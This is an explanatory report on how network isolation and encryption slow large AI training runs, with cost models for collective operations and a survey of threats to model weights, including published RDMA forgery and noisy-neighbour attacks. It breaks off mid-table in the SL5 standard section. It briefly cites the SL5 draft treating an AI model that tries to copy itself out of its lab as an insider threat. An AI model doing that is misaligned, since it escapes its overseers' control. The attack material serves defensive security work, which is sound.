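# What network isolation and encryption cost large AI training runs

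## How training traffic works and what can be done to protect it

Developers train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs that do the arithmetic of machine learning at high speed. A large model can occupy thousands of accelerators, which exchange data many times a second during training. Some of that data consists of the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns. An attacker may therefore be able to copy the model by reading the cluster's network traffic, or damage it by altering that traffic. Network isolation and encryption defend against these attacks, but both add work to data transfers, and training takes longer whenever an accelerator has to wait for that work.

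Training creates network traffic because a single accelerator can neither hold a large model nor train it in a reasonable time. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, puts the size of a 100-billion-parameter model at about 200 GB, and training often takes four to ten times that much memory. By the tutorial's rough estimate, training even a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) would take a single GPU more than three years. Developers therefore split the work across accelerators, which have to exchange data to keep their parts consistent.

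### One training step

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the model layer by layer to produce a prediction for each next token. The intermediate results that one layer passes to the next are called activations. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed. Once the system has gradients for the whole batch, it adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step begins.

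The simplest way to spread training over many accelerators is data parallelism. Each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and works on different text, so each ends the backward pass with different gradients. If each applied only its own gradients, the copies would diverge. The accelerators therefore first combine their gradients using an all-reduce, which adds up one array from every accelerator and gives each of them the sum. An all-reduce is a collective operation, an exchange in which every accelerator in a group takes part.

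A common method for an all-reduce arranges the accelerators in a ring, where each sends only to its neighbour. Suppose that accelerator A sends to B, B to C, and C back to A, and that each holds an array of three numbers. In every round, each accelerator sends one number onward:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After round 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
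| After round 2 | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After round 3 | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After round 4 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

In each of the first two rounds, every accelerator adds the number it receives to its own, and by the end each holds one finished sum. In the last two rounds, the accelerators pass the finished sums around the ring to replace the partial ones. Each half can also be used on its own as a collective operation, called reduce-scatter for the first half and all-gather for the second.

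With *n* accelerators, the ring takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds, and each accelerator sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the array. Avesani and colleagues use a model about the size of GPT-2, an early language model with some 128 million parameters. The gradients of their model fill 256 MB. Eight accelerators would need 14 rounds to combine them, and each would send 448 MB in total. An accelerator cannot pass on a partial sum until it receives it, so the rounds must happen in order and one slow link delays the whole ring. The software library that runs the collectives can instead arrange the accelerators in a tree, which takes only about 2 log₂ *n* rounds. The tree suits small arrays, while the ring makes better use of the links when arrays are large.

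Avesani and colleagues also timed this kind of training on a small cluster. The all-reduce took 15% of each step with two GPUs and about 24% with seven, although the amount of text per GPU stayed the same. Their machines had links of 10 gigabits per second, a small fraction of what a current training cluster has, so the percentages do not carry over, but the increase with more GPUs is still informative.

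### Which kind of training needs which exchange

Data parallelism in its plain form works only if the whole model fits on one accelerator. For larger models developers also split the model, and they usually combine several ways of doing so. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* matches each of them to the exchanges it needs:

| Way of dividing the work | What travels | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
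| Data parallel: full copies, different text | Gradients | All-reduce |
| Sharded data parallel: each accelerator stores a slice of the parameters | Parameters and gradients | All-gather and reduce-scatter |
| Tensor parallel: several accelerators share the arithmetic of one layer | Activations | All-reduce, or its two halves |
| Pipeline parallel: each accelerator holds some of the layers | Activations and their gradients | Direct sends between neighbours |
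| Expert parallel: each accelerator holds some of the experts | Tokens, in their numerical form | All-to-all |

For an eavesdropper the sharded variant is the most rewarding, because the parameters themselves cross the network in every step.

Tensor parallelism exchanges data far more often than data parallelism. In the GPT-2-sized example, plain data parallelism needs one all-reduce of 256 MB per update. Tensor parallelism needs four per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each of about 50 MB. Across the model's 12 layers, that makes 48 all-reduces for every portion of text, with one every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. A small fixed delay on each exchange would therefore hardly slow data parallelism, but it would be repeated dozens of times in tensor parallelism.

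Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and the token goes to those with the highest scores. This lets the model have many parameters while using only some of them for each token. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token.

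The experts usually sit on different accelerators, so the tokens have to travel. In a first exchange, the dispatch, every accelerator sends each of its tokens to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts. The experts do their work, and a second exchange, the combine, returns the results to where the tokens came from. Both are all-to-all operations, in which every accelerator sends a different piece of data to every other. The backward pass needs two more. If the router spreads the tokens evenly over *n* accelerators, each accelerator sends about

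*T* × *K* × *h* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

numbers per exchange, where *T* is the count of its tokens, *K* the number of experts per token and *h* the count of numbers that represent one token. The last factor is there because one token in *n* already sits on the right accelerator. For the GPT-2-sized example, with eight accelerators and one expert per token, this comes to about 44 MB per exchange and 175 MB per layer once the backward pass is included.

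Real routing is less even. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the same two exchanges in a trained model answering queries. The amounts depend on the router's choices, so nobody can fix in advance how much, if anything, one accelerator will send another. These exchanges also take a lot of time even without added protection. According to NVIDIA, all-to-all traffic in unoptimized code can take up to 60% of training time for models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several servers. Much of NVIDIA's report is about reducing that share, largely by letting computation continue while the data travels.

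### The two networks

Data inside a training job travels over two kinds of network. Accelerator links are short, very fast connections between the accelerators in one server or rack. NVIDIA's version is called NVLink. According to NVIDIA's preliminary specifications, sixth-generation NVLink gives each Rubin GPU 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth and connects 72 of them in a rack. The previous generation had half that bandwidth.

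The server network joins servers or racks into one cluster over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers and AI clusters. It currently provides 1.6 terabits per second for each Rubin GPU, according to NVIDIA. The ConnectX-9 network card that supplies this bandwidth runs at up to 800 gigabits per second per port (NVIDIA, 2026).

The NVLink speed is given in bytes and adds up both directions, while the port speed is given in bits and counts only one. Measured in bytes in one direction, a Rubin GPU can send about 1.8 terabytes per second over its accelerator links and 0.2 over the server network, a ratio of nine to one. Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges, especially those of tensor parallelism, on the accelerator links, and let data and pipeline parallelism cross between servers. All-to-all traffic may use both. The traffic also comes in bursts.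 Avesani and colleagues describe accelerators that compute for some milliseconds while sending little, then send as fast as the links allow. Equipment that inspects or encrypts this traffic has to keep up with the peak rate, even if the average is much lower.

On the server network, large training jobs rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. In ordinary networking, the operating system handles incoming and outgoing data and copies it several times, which takes up processor time. With RDMA, a program first registers a region of memory with the network card, which then moves data in and out of that region on its own. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes the registration procedure step by step. In GPU clusters, the region can be in GPU memory. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*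 (2026) puts RDMA's delays in the range of microseconds.

Much security software runs in the operating system, so data that bypasses the operating system also bypasses its access controls, as Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoCE BALBOA*. RDMA has some safeguards, such as keys for memory regions and checks on packet numbers, but Heer and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers easily took over existing connections. The common form of RDMA over Ethernet also has no built-in encryption, so anyone on the network path can read the packet headers and contents. Adding this protection in the operating system would lose the speed that RDMA was adopted for, so the protection has to go into hardware that the data already passes through.

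### Three kinds of protection

In network segmentation, the operator assigns machines to groups, and network cards or switches block packets between groups. This stops outsiders and other customers of the same cloud from reaching a training job's machines. It protects much less against an intruder who already controls a machine in the group. Dividing a single job into smaller segments is also hard, because in an all-to-all operation every machine in the group needs to contact every other.

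An inline policy check tests traffic as it crosses the network and decides whether to let it pass. It can block forbidden traffic even from a machine that belongs to the group, but only if someone has written a rule against that traffic. Such checks can run in a switch or on a network card. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes Bedrock, a system that keeps a register of permitted RDMA connections and uses a program in the switch to forward only packets from registered parties. This is similar to segmentation but works connection by connection. Heer and colleagues go further and place a small machine-learning model on the network card to inspect the contents of packets as they arrive.

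Authenticated encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key and detects changes to it. In the usual method, AES-GCM, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The AES cipher uses the key to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the data to scramble it. The sender then computes a short tag from the scrambled data and the key. The receiver computes the tag again, and a mismatch means the data changed in transit. This protects against wiretapping and tampering on cables and in switches, but not against an intruder on a machine that holds the key, who can read everything the machine can.

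Encryption can run on the accelerator, on the network card or in a switch, and its location determines how much of the path stays exposed. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, study the strictest arrangement, NVIDIA's confidential computing. This hardware protection keeps code and data secret even from whoever controls the host machine. It treats only the processor and GPU packages as safe, so all data leaving a package must be encrypted, even on the accelerator links within a single server. In the ring of three shown above, each accelerator would encrypt four times and decrypt four times for one all-reduce, and the count rises with every accelerator added. Encryption on the network card protects traffic between servers but not on the accelerator links. The card that Heer and colleagues built uses AES in its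 most basic mode, which hides the contents but doesn't detect changes, as authenticated encryption would.

Encryption also conflicts with in-network reduction, in which switches add up data themselves and spare the accelerators part of the all-reduce. Both NVLink switches and current InfiniBand switches can do this. A switch cannot add up numbers encrypted with AES-GCM unless it holds the keys, and a switch that holds the keys is one more place from which someone could steal the data.

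### Inside the job or around it

Operators can also apply each of these protections at the job boundary, which encloses all the machines running one training job. Clusters commonly have a separate frontend network for traffic that crosses this boundary, which consists of incoming training text, saved copies of the model going to storage, logs, and administrators' access. None of this traffic occurs between two rounds of an all-reduce, so delaying it seldom holds up the accelerators. Inside the boundary, the same protection would have to handle exchanges that can occur every millisecond or two, at the full speed of links built to be as fast as possible.

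Some people would protect only the boundary around a training job, because they regard the machines inside as one large computer whose internal connections need no protection. Others expect an attacker to eventually gain control of one machine among thousands, and want to limit what that machine can read or change. They disagree about whether segmentation, policy checks and encryption must also apply inside the job, and much of the disagreement depends on how many accelerator hours those measures would take up.

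## How added delay and lost bandwidth slow a training step

Network isolation and encryption make each data exchange take longer, and accelerators sit idle for some of that extra time. The arithmetic for both effects is simple enough for either side of the dispute to accept, but they disagree about which values to use.

### The time one exchange takes

Engineers usually estimate the length of an exchange as a fixed time plus a time that grows with its size. For the ring all-reduce described earlier, with *N* accelerators and an array of *S* bytes, this gives

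time = *F* + 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S* / *B*

*F* is the fixed time per operation, required even for a tiny array, and *B* is the bandwidth. Other exchanges follow the same formula with a different number of bytes.

The formula is crude, but it fits measurements well. *HierMoE* (2025) compares straight lines of this kind with measured times for seven types of all-to-all, and each line accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, fitted a similar formula to all-reduce and all-to-all operations on 4 to 32 H100 GPUs. Its average error was 11% within a server and 8% between servers. To get that close, they had to split the fixed cost into three parts:

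| Part of the fixed cost | Within a server | Between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Once per exchange | 5.9 µs | 26.5 µs |
| For each round | 0.8 µs | 1.4 µs |
| For each destination | 0.32 µs | 0.34 µs |

Protection can add to any of these parts. Setting up an encryption routine before the data leaves might take a few microseconds (µs) once per exchange. Encrypting and decrypting the data sent between neighbours adds time at every hop. Cerar (2026), in *Enhancing the Performance Analysis of NCCL GPU Collectives*, recorded timestamps inside NVIDIA's library for collectives and found that a single all-reduce consists of a sequence of send, receive and reduce steps. A delay at each hop therefore recurs throughout that sequence. Within a server, one extra microsecond per hop would more than double the time a round takes.

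Protection can also lower the bandwidth *B* when a cipher or an inspecting device cannot keep up with the link, or when security headers and tags take up part of its capacity.

### A worked example

Suppose eight accelerators form a ring with 400 GB/s of bandwidth and a fixed time of 20 µs per all-reduce. Protection adds 12 µs to the fixed time and leaves 89% of the bandwidth, or 356 GB/s. All these numbers are assumptions, but the 20 µs is realistic, since the values of Choi and colleagues give about 22 µs for 14 rounds within one server.

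| Array | Unprotected | Protected | Increase | From the fixed cost | From lost bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 4.40 ms | 4.95 ms | 13% | 0.01 ms | 0.54 ms |
| 1 MB | 24 µs | 37 µs | 51% | 12 µs | 0.5 µs |

Lost bandwidth causes almost all of the slowdown in the large all-reduce, while added delay causes almost all of it in the small one. The two effects are equal at about 22 MB. A vendor who advertises encryption at line rate therefore addresses the main cause of slowdown for gigabyte arrays but tells buyers little about how small arrays will perform.

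The example counts the 12 µs delay once. If it recurred at each of the 14 hops, it would add 168 µs. The 1 GB all-reduce would then take 16% longer than without protection, which is not much worse than before, but the 1 MB one would take about eight times as long. The added time grows with the size of the ring. With 1,024 accelerators, a ring needs 2,046 rounds, so the same delay would add about 25 ms. A tree needs only about 20 rounds, so it would add 0.24 ms. A delay at every hop would therefore lead developers to use trees for larger arrays than they do today, even though trees make poorer use of the links.

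### From the exchange to the step

A longer exchange delays the step only if the accelerators have no other work to run in the meantime. Engineers call this waiting time exposed communication. If exposed communication makes up 10% of a step and protection lengthens that communication by 13%, the step takes 1.3% longer. If it makes up 40%, the step takes about 5% longer. If the exposed exchanges are small ones that take 51% longer, the step takes about 5% longer at the 10% share and about 20% longer at the 40% share.

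How developers divide the model determines which of these cases applies. In the GPT-2-sized example, protection with the numbers assumed above would add 0.15 ms to the single all-reduce that data parallelism needs per update. Tensor parallelism needs 48 smaller all-reduces per portion of text, and protection would add 39 µs to each, or 1.9 ms in total. That is more than twelve times as much, and the difference grows when an update covers several portions, as it often does.

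In data parallelism, the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the all-reduce for those layers can run while the accelerators still work on the earlier ones. In tensor parallelism, the next calculation usually needs the result of the exchange, so the accelerators have less to compute while they wait. AMD lists settings that overlap both kinds of traffic with computation, but offers the one for tensor parallelism only where the software supports it.

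### When overlap hides the cost

Added communication time doesn't lengthen a training step as long as there is spare computation to overlap with it. Suppose an exchange runs alongside 10 ms of independent computation, and protection lengthens the exchange by 13%. An 8 ms exchange grows to about 9 ms, which still fits within the computation, so the step takes no longer. A 10 ms exchange grows to 11.3 ms, which adds 1.3 ms to the step. For an 11 ms exchange, the exposed time, which is the part that computation doesn't cover, rises from 1 ms to 2.4 ms. Multiplying the original exposed time by 1.13 would give only about 1.1 ms, which is far too low.

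*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of mixture-of-experts models, gives a condition for hiding expert traffic completely behind computation. Each time a token goes to an expert, the accelerator performs 6*hd* arithmetic operations, where *h* is the number of values that represent the token and *d* is the width of the expert. Sending the token and returning the result moves 3*h* bytes, with each value taking one byte on the way out and two on the way back. That makes 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 for the largest model in the series. Communication can stay hidden if the accelerator has at least 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations it performs per second.

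An accelerator that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second, again an assumed number, needs about 326 GB/s. If its links provide 400 GB/s, encryption that leaves 89% of this adds no time, because 356 GB/s is still enough. If they provide 350 GB/s, the same encryption leaves 312 GB/s, and the expert layers take about 4% longer. Correct measurements of the slowdown from the same encryption could therefore differ considerably between two clusters.

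Choi and colleagues found a similar threshold when they modelled 64 GPUs serving a trained model. With overlap and at least 60 ms allowed per output token, links of 150 GB/s gave almost the same throughput as links of 450 GB/s, but links of 50 GB/s did not. These particular speeds do not apply to training, which divides its work differently.

DeepSeek's condition also includes only bandwidth. DeepSeek overlaps communication with computation by splitting the experts into small groups, so the accelerator computes for one group while tokens for the next are in transit. Each split makes the messages smaller and more numerous, so any fixed delay per message recurs more often and may be harder to hide behind computation. DeepSeek reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times from this method, but these are for serving a trained model rather than training one.

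For training, NVIDIA describes a method that runs the forward pass of one portion of text alongside the backward pass of another, so the GPU can work on one while the other's tokens are in transit. In a test with DeepSeek-V3 on H100 GPUs, all-to-all traffic took 30–40% of each training iteration without this method, even with an optimized exchange. With it, 93% of the communication time overlapped with computation, and waiting for the rest took less than 5% of each iteration. The first forward pass and the last backward pass have no other pass to overlap with, so the GPUs still wait for their traffic.

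These figures allow a rough estimate of how much protection would slow such a job. Suppose a 100 ms step includes 35 ms of all-to-all communication. Overlapping 93% of that communication with computation shortens the step to about 67 ms, including 2.5 ms of waiting. Protection that lengthens every exchange by 13% adds 4.6 ms of communication. If there is enough computation to cover the additional hidden part, the step becomes only 0.3 ms longer, or 0.5%. If there is none to spare, the full 4.6 ms is exposed and the step takes almost 7% longer. Even with good overlap, the slowdown therefore depends on how much computation is left to cover extra communication. NVIDIA suggests that there may be little left in models with many small experts. Traffic between servers can take about half of a layer's time in these models, and the neighbouring calculations are often too short to cover it.

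Overlap can also slow computation. In NVIDIA's test, communication occupied 20 of each GPU's processor blocks, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, tried two overlap schemes in the Allen Institute for AI's training software and adopted neither. They found that communication can slow the computation running beside it by more time than the overlap saves. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that a chip whose processors, memory and network all run at full load may reach its power limit and have to slow down. Encryption on the accelerator would be another task competing for these resources. Developers who give up overlap avoid these slowdowns, but then all their communication is exposed, and any delay from protection lengthens the training step by its full amount.

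### All-to-all in large groups

As the group in an all-to-all grows, each accelerator sends about the same amount of data but splits it into more, smaller messages. *HybridEP* (2025), a paper on spreading experts over several data centres, concludes that the time also stays almost constant, because its formula includes no fixed time per message. Choi and colleagues found that measured times do rise with the number of GPUs, so their formula adds time for each destination.

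The next table assumes that each accelerator starts with 64 MB of data, links run at 400 GB/s, messages are sent one after another, and protection adds 1 µs to each message.

| Accelerators | Pairs | Size of one message | Transfer time | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 8 MB | 140 µs | 7 µs (5%) |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1 MB | 158 µs | 63 µs (40%) |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 63 kB | 160 µs | 1,023 µs (640%) |

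The number of pairs is *N*(*N* − 1)/2. If each pair has its own key, the number of keys grows just as quickly. The last column is a pessimistic estimate, since hardware that handles several messages at once would add less. Software can also send fewer messages by relaying data through other accelerators. One such method, which Choi and colleagues include in their model, needs 6 sends per accelerator instead of 63 in a group of 64. But it moves about three times as many bytes, so any loss of bandwidth would slow it more.

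Published layouts do not go as far as 1,024 accelerators per group. NVIDIA's layout for DeepSeek-V3 divides the 256 experts of a layer among 64 GPUs, four on each. NVIDIA measured how long one dispatch takes, with its standard all-to-all and with an optimized method that does not send the same token to a GPU twice:

| GPUs in the group | H100, standard | H100, optimized | GB200, standard | GB200, optimized |
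|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,265 µs | 661 µs | 735 µs | 391 µs |
| 16 | 5,774 µs | 1,485 µs | 743 µs | 578 µs |
| 32 | 8,059 µs | 3,064 µs | 769 µs | 612 µs |
| 64 | 9,164 µs | 4,626 µs | 930 µs | 675 µs |

H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs, so groups of more than eight have to use the much slower network between servers. GB200 racks connect all 64 GPUs with accelerator links. Even there, the standard exchange takes 27% longer with 64 GPUs than with 8, although each GPU sends only 12.5% more data.

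A fixed delay slows faster hardware by a larger percentage. An extra 12 µs per dispatch would add 0.3% to the optimized H100 time for 64 GPUs and 1.8% to the GB200 time. If the 12 µs recurred for each of the 63 destinations, the total of 756 µs would add 16% to the H100 time and more than double the GB200 time.

Developers can also keep the all-to-all small. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose experts sit on the eight GPUs of one server, while sharded data parallelism connects the servers. In this layout, encryption on the network cards would affect the collection of parameters from other servers, which involves larger pieces of data, but not the all-to-all.

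NVIDIA's optimized method keeps the group of 64, but each GPU exchanges data across the server network only with the GPU in the same position in every other server. The data then travels over the accelerator links. With eight GPUs per server, this reduces the number of pairs communicating across the server network from 1,792 to 224. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes another scheme, in which servers first collect one another's data and then distribute it internally. This scheme raised training throughput by about 15% for groups of 16. Both methods were designed for speed, but they would also reduce the number of connections to protect.

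Measurements from 2026 show how much of a step the all-to-all can take if nothing hides it. Gulhane, Anthony and Millidge (2026), in *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining*, timed a 13.6-billion-parameter model with 128 experts per layer on servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs each:

| Layout | Two experts per token | Six experts per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, one server | 13.5% | 24.0% |
| 32 GPUs, four servers | 44.8% | 60.4% |

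Protection that lengthened these exchanges by 13% would lengthen the step by about 2% in the best case and 8% in the worst. Both estimates count time spent waiting for other GPUs as exchange time. They also depend on the server network, which provided 100 gigabits per second per GPU, an eighth of the port speed of NVIDIA's newest card. Faster networks reduce the share of the step spent on exchanges, but faster accelerators increase it by shortening the computation.

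Gulhane and colleagues then placed experts that tokens often choose together on the same GPU and sent each token to a GPU only once. In the most favourable layout, the whole step ran 1.41 times as fast. That gain is much larger than the assumed slowdown from protection, so in principle it could offset the slowdown from encryption. But a developer who cares about speed would want the gain with or without encryption, and would still count the slowdown from encryption separately.

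### One slow link delays everyone

So far we have assumed that protection adds the same delay every time. In practice, a device may occasionally take longer, for example because a queue fills up or a key needs renewal. Such a device, called a straggler, delays the whole collective operation, which ends only when every member has finished.

A delay that is rare on any one link can occur in most steps of a large job. If each of *N* links is late in a fraction *p* of steps, independently of the others, the share of steps with at least one late link is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Assuming each link is late in 0.1% of steps, that share is about 64% for 1,024 links and 6% for 64 links.

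If each such delay lasts 1 ms, a test of a single link would show an average delay of 1 µs per step, which the tester might dismiss, but the job as a whole would lose about 0.64 ms per step. That loss is still negligible if a step takes a second, but delays of 100 ms would lengthen the step by more than 6%. Tests of protection therefore need to report how often long delays occur and how long they last, since an average from one link shows neither.

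Delays slow fewer steps if they coincide. If all links paused in the same 0.1% of steps, only those steps would be late. It is therefore better for all devices to do regular work, such as key renewal, at the same time than at random times.

Uneven routing produces stragglers even without isolation or encryption, because a GPU with popular experts receives more tokens than the others. In one of the single-server tests by Gulhane and colleagues, a change reduced the data sent between GPUs to less than a third, yet the all-to-all ran only 1.46 times as fast, because the busiest pair of GPUs determined how long it took. Bandwidth lost to isolation or encryption therefore delays the whole group when it is lost on the busiest link, but may cause no delay on a link that would have finished early.

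## The case for protecting traffic inside the training job

Supporters of protecting traffic inside the job accept that it may use extra accelerator hours, but they consider a stolen or damaged model the larger loss. In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND called a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. Developers spend heavily on data, algorithms and computing to produce the weights, and a thief who obtains them can use the model almost without restraint. In many training jobs, accelerators send weights to one another in every step, in readable form unless someone has set up encryption.

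### What an intruder could read or change

A tap on a single link can be enough to copy a model. In sharded data parallelism, each accelerator collects the others' slices of the parameters in every step. If the accelerators form a single ring, all those slices arrive over the link from one neighbour. With 1,024 accelerators, a tap on that link would capture 99.9% of the model within one step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 200 GB, which fits on a portable drive. Real jobs spread traffic over several links and often divide the layers too, so an attacker might need several taps. But an attacker who misses some packets in one step can collect nearly identical ones in the next.

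Tampering is the greater danger for gradients. In the ring of three accelerators described earlier, B sends C the partial sum 11. If someone changes it to 1,011 on the way, all three accelerators finish with 1,111 instead of 111. Their copies of the model still agree, so comparing them would not reveal the change. RDMA packets carry checksums, but computing these requires no secret key, so an attacker can generate matching checksums for the altered data.

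Someone who reads activations may learn about the training text, which matters if it is confidential.

### Who might get onto the network

An attacker might tap a connection. Lee and colleagues consider both NVLink and PCIe (which connects a server's processor to its GPUs) open to interception and tampering. An outsider can hardly reach these connections in a locked data centre, but a technician or someone who handles the equipment before delivery might.

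An attacker who controls a switch or network card doesn't need a tap, because the job's traffic already passes through the device. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who proposed an encrypted form of RDMA called sRDMA in 2020, warn that such an attacker can alter packets as well as read them. If a machine loads program code over the network, altered packets could make it run the attacker's code.

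A developer who rents accelerators also has to consider the cloud operator, which controls the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines. Lee and colleagues point out that a curious operator, or an intruder who has broken into the operator's systems, can use this control to inspect or copy weights and training data. A barrier around the job does little to prevent this, because the operator runs the machines inside it.

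The remaining attacker is another user of the same cluster, who may be able to exploit weaknesses in RDMA itself.

### Weaknesses in RDMA

Any machine that presents the right RDMA key and address for a region of memory can read or write that region, with no other check on who sent the request. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes this as suitable for trusted supercomputers but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key could let one customer copy another's data at high speed without detection.

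Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, showed that an attacker may not need a leak. In the code published with the paper, Taranov and Rothenberger list ten weaknesses. Some let an attacker predict values that should be secret or hard to guess, because network cards generated memory keys with too little randomness and numbered connections in sequence. Another is that the protocols lack encryption and authentication. The researchers used these weaknesses to forge packets that appeared to come from another machine, access memory without permission and interrupt connections.

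A follow-up study, *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), made forging easier. It tested 31 network cards, covering five models from Broadcom and Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA). All of the cards still numbered connections in sequence, from a low starting value that stayed the same after a restart. To forge a packet, an attacker has to match both the connection number and a packet counter with about 16.8 million possible values. The researchers' tool tried every counter value in 1.6 seconds. It ran from an ordinary user account on one of the two connected machines and could inject packets even into the operating system's own connections.

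The forgery also worked against IPsec, a common method of encrypting network traffic. The network card applied the same IPsec keys to every user of the machine, so it encrypted the forged packets like genuine ones. IPsec does stop the same forgery from a different machine, where the attacker also needs administrator rights.

These results matter less to a developer who rents whole servers, because the attack from an ordinary account works only if that account is on the victim's machine and shares its network card. They matter more once an intruder has access to one of the job's servers, which is the situation supporters of internal protection want to prepare for.

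Other attacks slow a job down without reading any data. Switches signal network cards to send more slowly when a link is congested, and in the 2022 tests these notices had no protection against forgery. Taranov and colleagues used forged notices to reduce a connection from 2,713 MB per second to 0.04. In a training job, every accelerator in the same collective operation would have to wait for that connection.

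A neighbour can have a similar effect using only valid requests. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran two users on one 100-gigabit-per-second network card. When one user opened 100 connections, the other's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second, although the link was less than half full. The card has only about 2 MB of fast memory for data such as the state of each connection, and the new connections displaced the other user's entries. *Noisy Neighbor* reports a loss of 93.9% from a similar attack on a newer card, NVIDIA's BlueField-3. Encryption does not prevent these attacks. Wang and colleagues limit how many connections each user can open, which cut the loss in their tests to 0.08%. However, they describe their software as a way to contain misbehaving users rather than as a security boundary.

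### What has been fixed since 2021

Vendors and Linux developers continue to repair individual flaws. NVIDIA has fixed a 2025 vulnerability in its network-card driver, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-68425 kernel* (2026) records another in the part of Linux that manages InfiniBand networks. Neither repair adds the missing authentication to RDMA. Taranov and colleagues proposed adding the sender's connection number to every packet, which would take only four bytes but require changing the InfiniBand standard. In 2025, Heer and colleagues still described RDMA's built-in checks as insufficient. It is unclear how many current cards still use predictable connection numbers.

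Encryption has made more progress. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), many RDMA network cards can now encrypt traffic in hardware, for example with Google's PSP protocol, without using the server's processor. This protects a cluster only if its operator turns it on. Such hardware is close to what the two ETH Zurich studies recommended. *Exploiting RDMA Mistakes in NVMe-oF Storage Applications* (Taranov, 2022) concluded that RDMA needs a secure transport, meaning a protocol that itself encrypts and authenticates what it carries.

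### Trusting only the chip packages

Confidential computing takes the argument furthest by trusting only the processor and GPU packages. Its threat model, which Lee and colleagues adopt from NVIDIA, assumes that the attacker already controls the operating system and hypervisor and can probe the wires between chips. GPU memory is trusted because it sits inside the package.

If the host machine may be hostile, so may everything it controls, including the network card. Encryption therefore has to start and end inside the packages. NVIDIA's system does this in three steps:

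1. The processor runs the developer's software in a protected virtual machine, which the hypervisor cannot read, and loads the GPU driver there.
2. The protected virtual machine agrees on a secret key with each GPU, and the GPUs agree on keys with one another.
3. The sending package encrypts each transfer with AES-GCM, and the receiving package checks and decrypts it.

Under this threat model, the attacker is already inside the training job, so the job boundary doesn't separate trusted machines from untrusted ones. Protection therefore has to include encryption between accelerators. Omitting it would save time but leave the weights readable on the wires.

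The model leaves out side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Lee and colleagues include physical attacks that probe the connections between chips, but the draft of a new security standard, discussed next, warns that the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the developers of the most capable models. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024. The draft, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and appeared as a preprint in May. All six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. They thank, among others, OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security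 Agency, but say these people do not necessarily endorse the document.

Current best practice at leading AI developers falls short of SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so, but does not ask them to meet it today. Its draft standard therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips.

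The standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Such an attacker may recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery or break into the building. The standard is meant mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of insider threat, although this draft of the standard has no measures specific to that threat.

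#### A boundary with encryption inside it

The draft first requires all work on the protected models to take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines for training, running and studying the models. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot write and try out code there. They and the AI systems that assist them run experiments elsewhere on the protected network.

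Three of the controls directly concern training traffic. Their numbering follows a widely used catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute.

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SC-8(1) | Accelerators in an enclave encrypt all data on the links between chips and detect changes to it |
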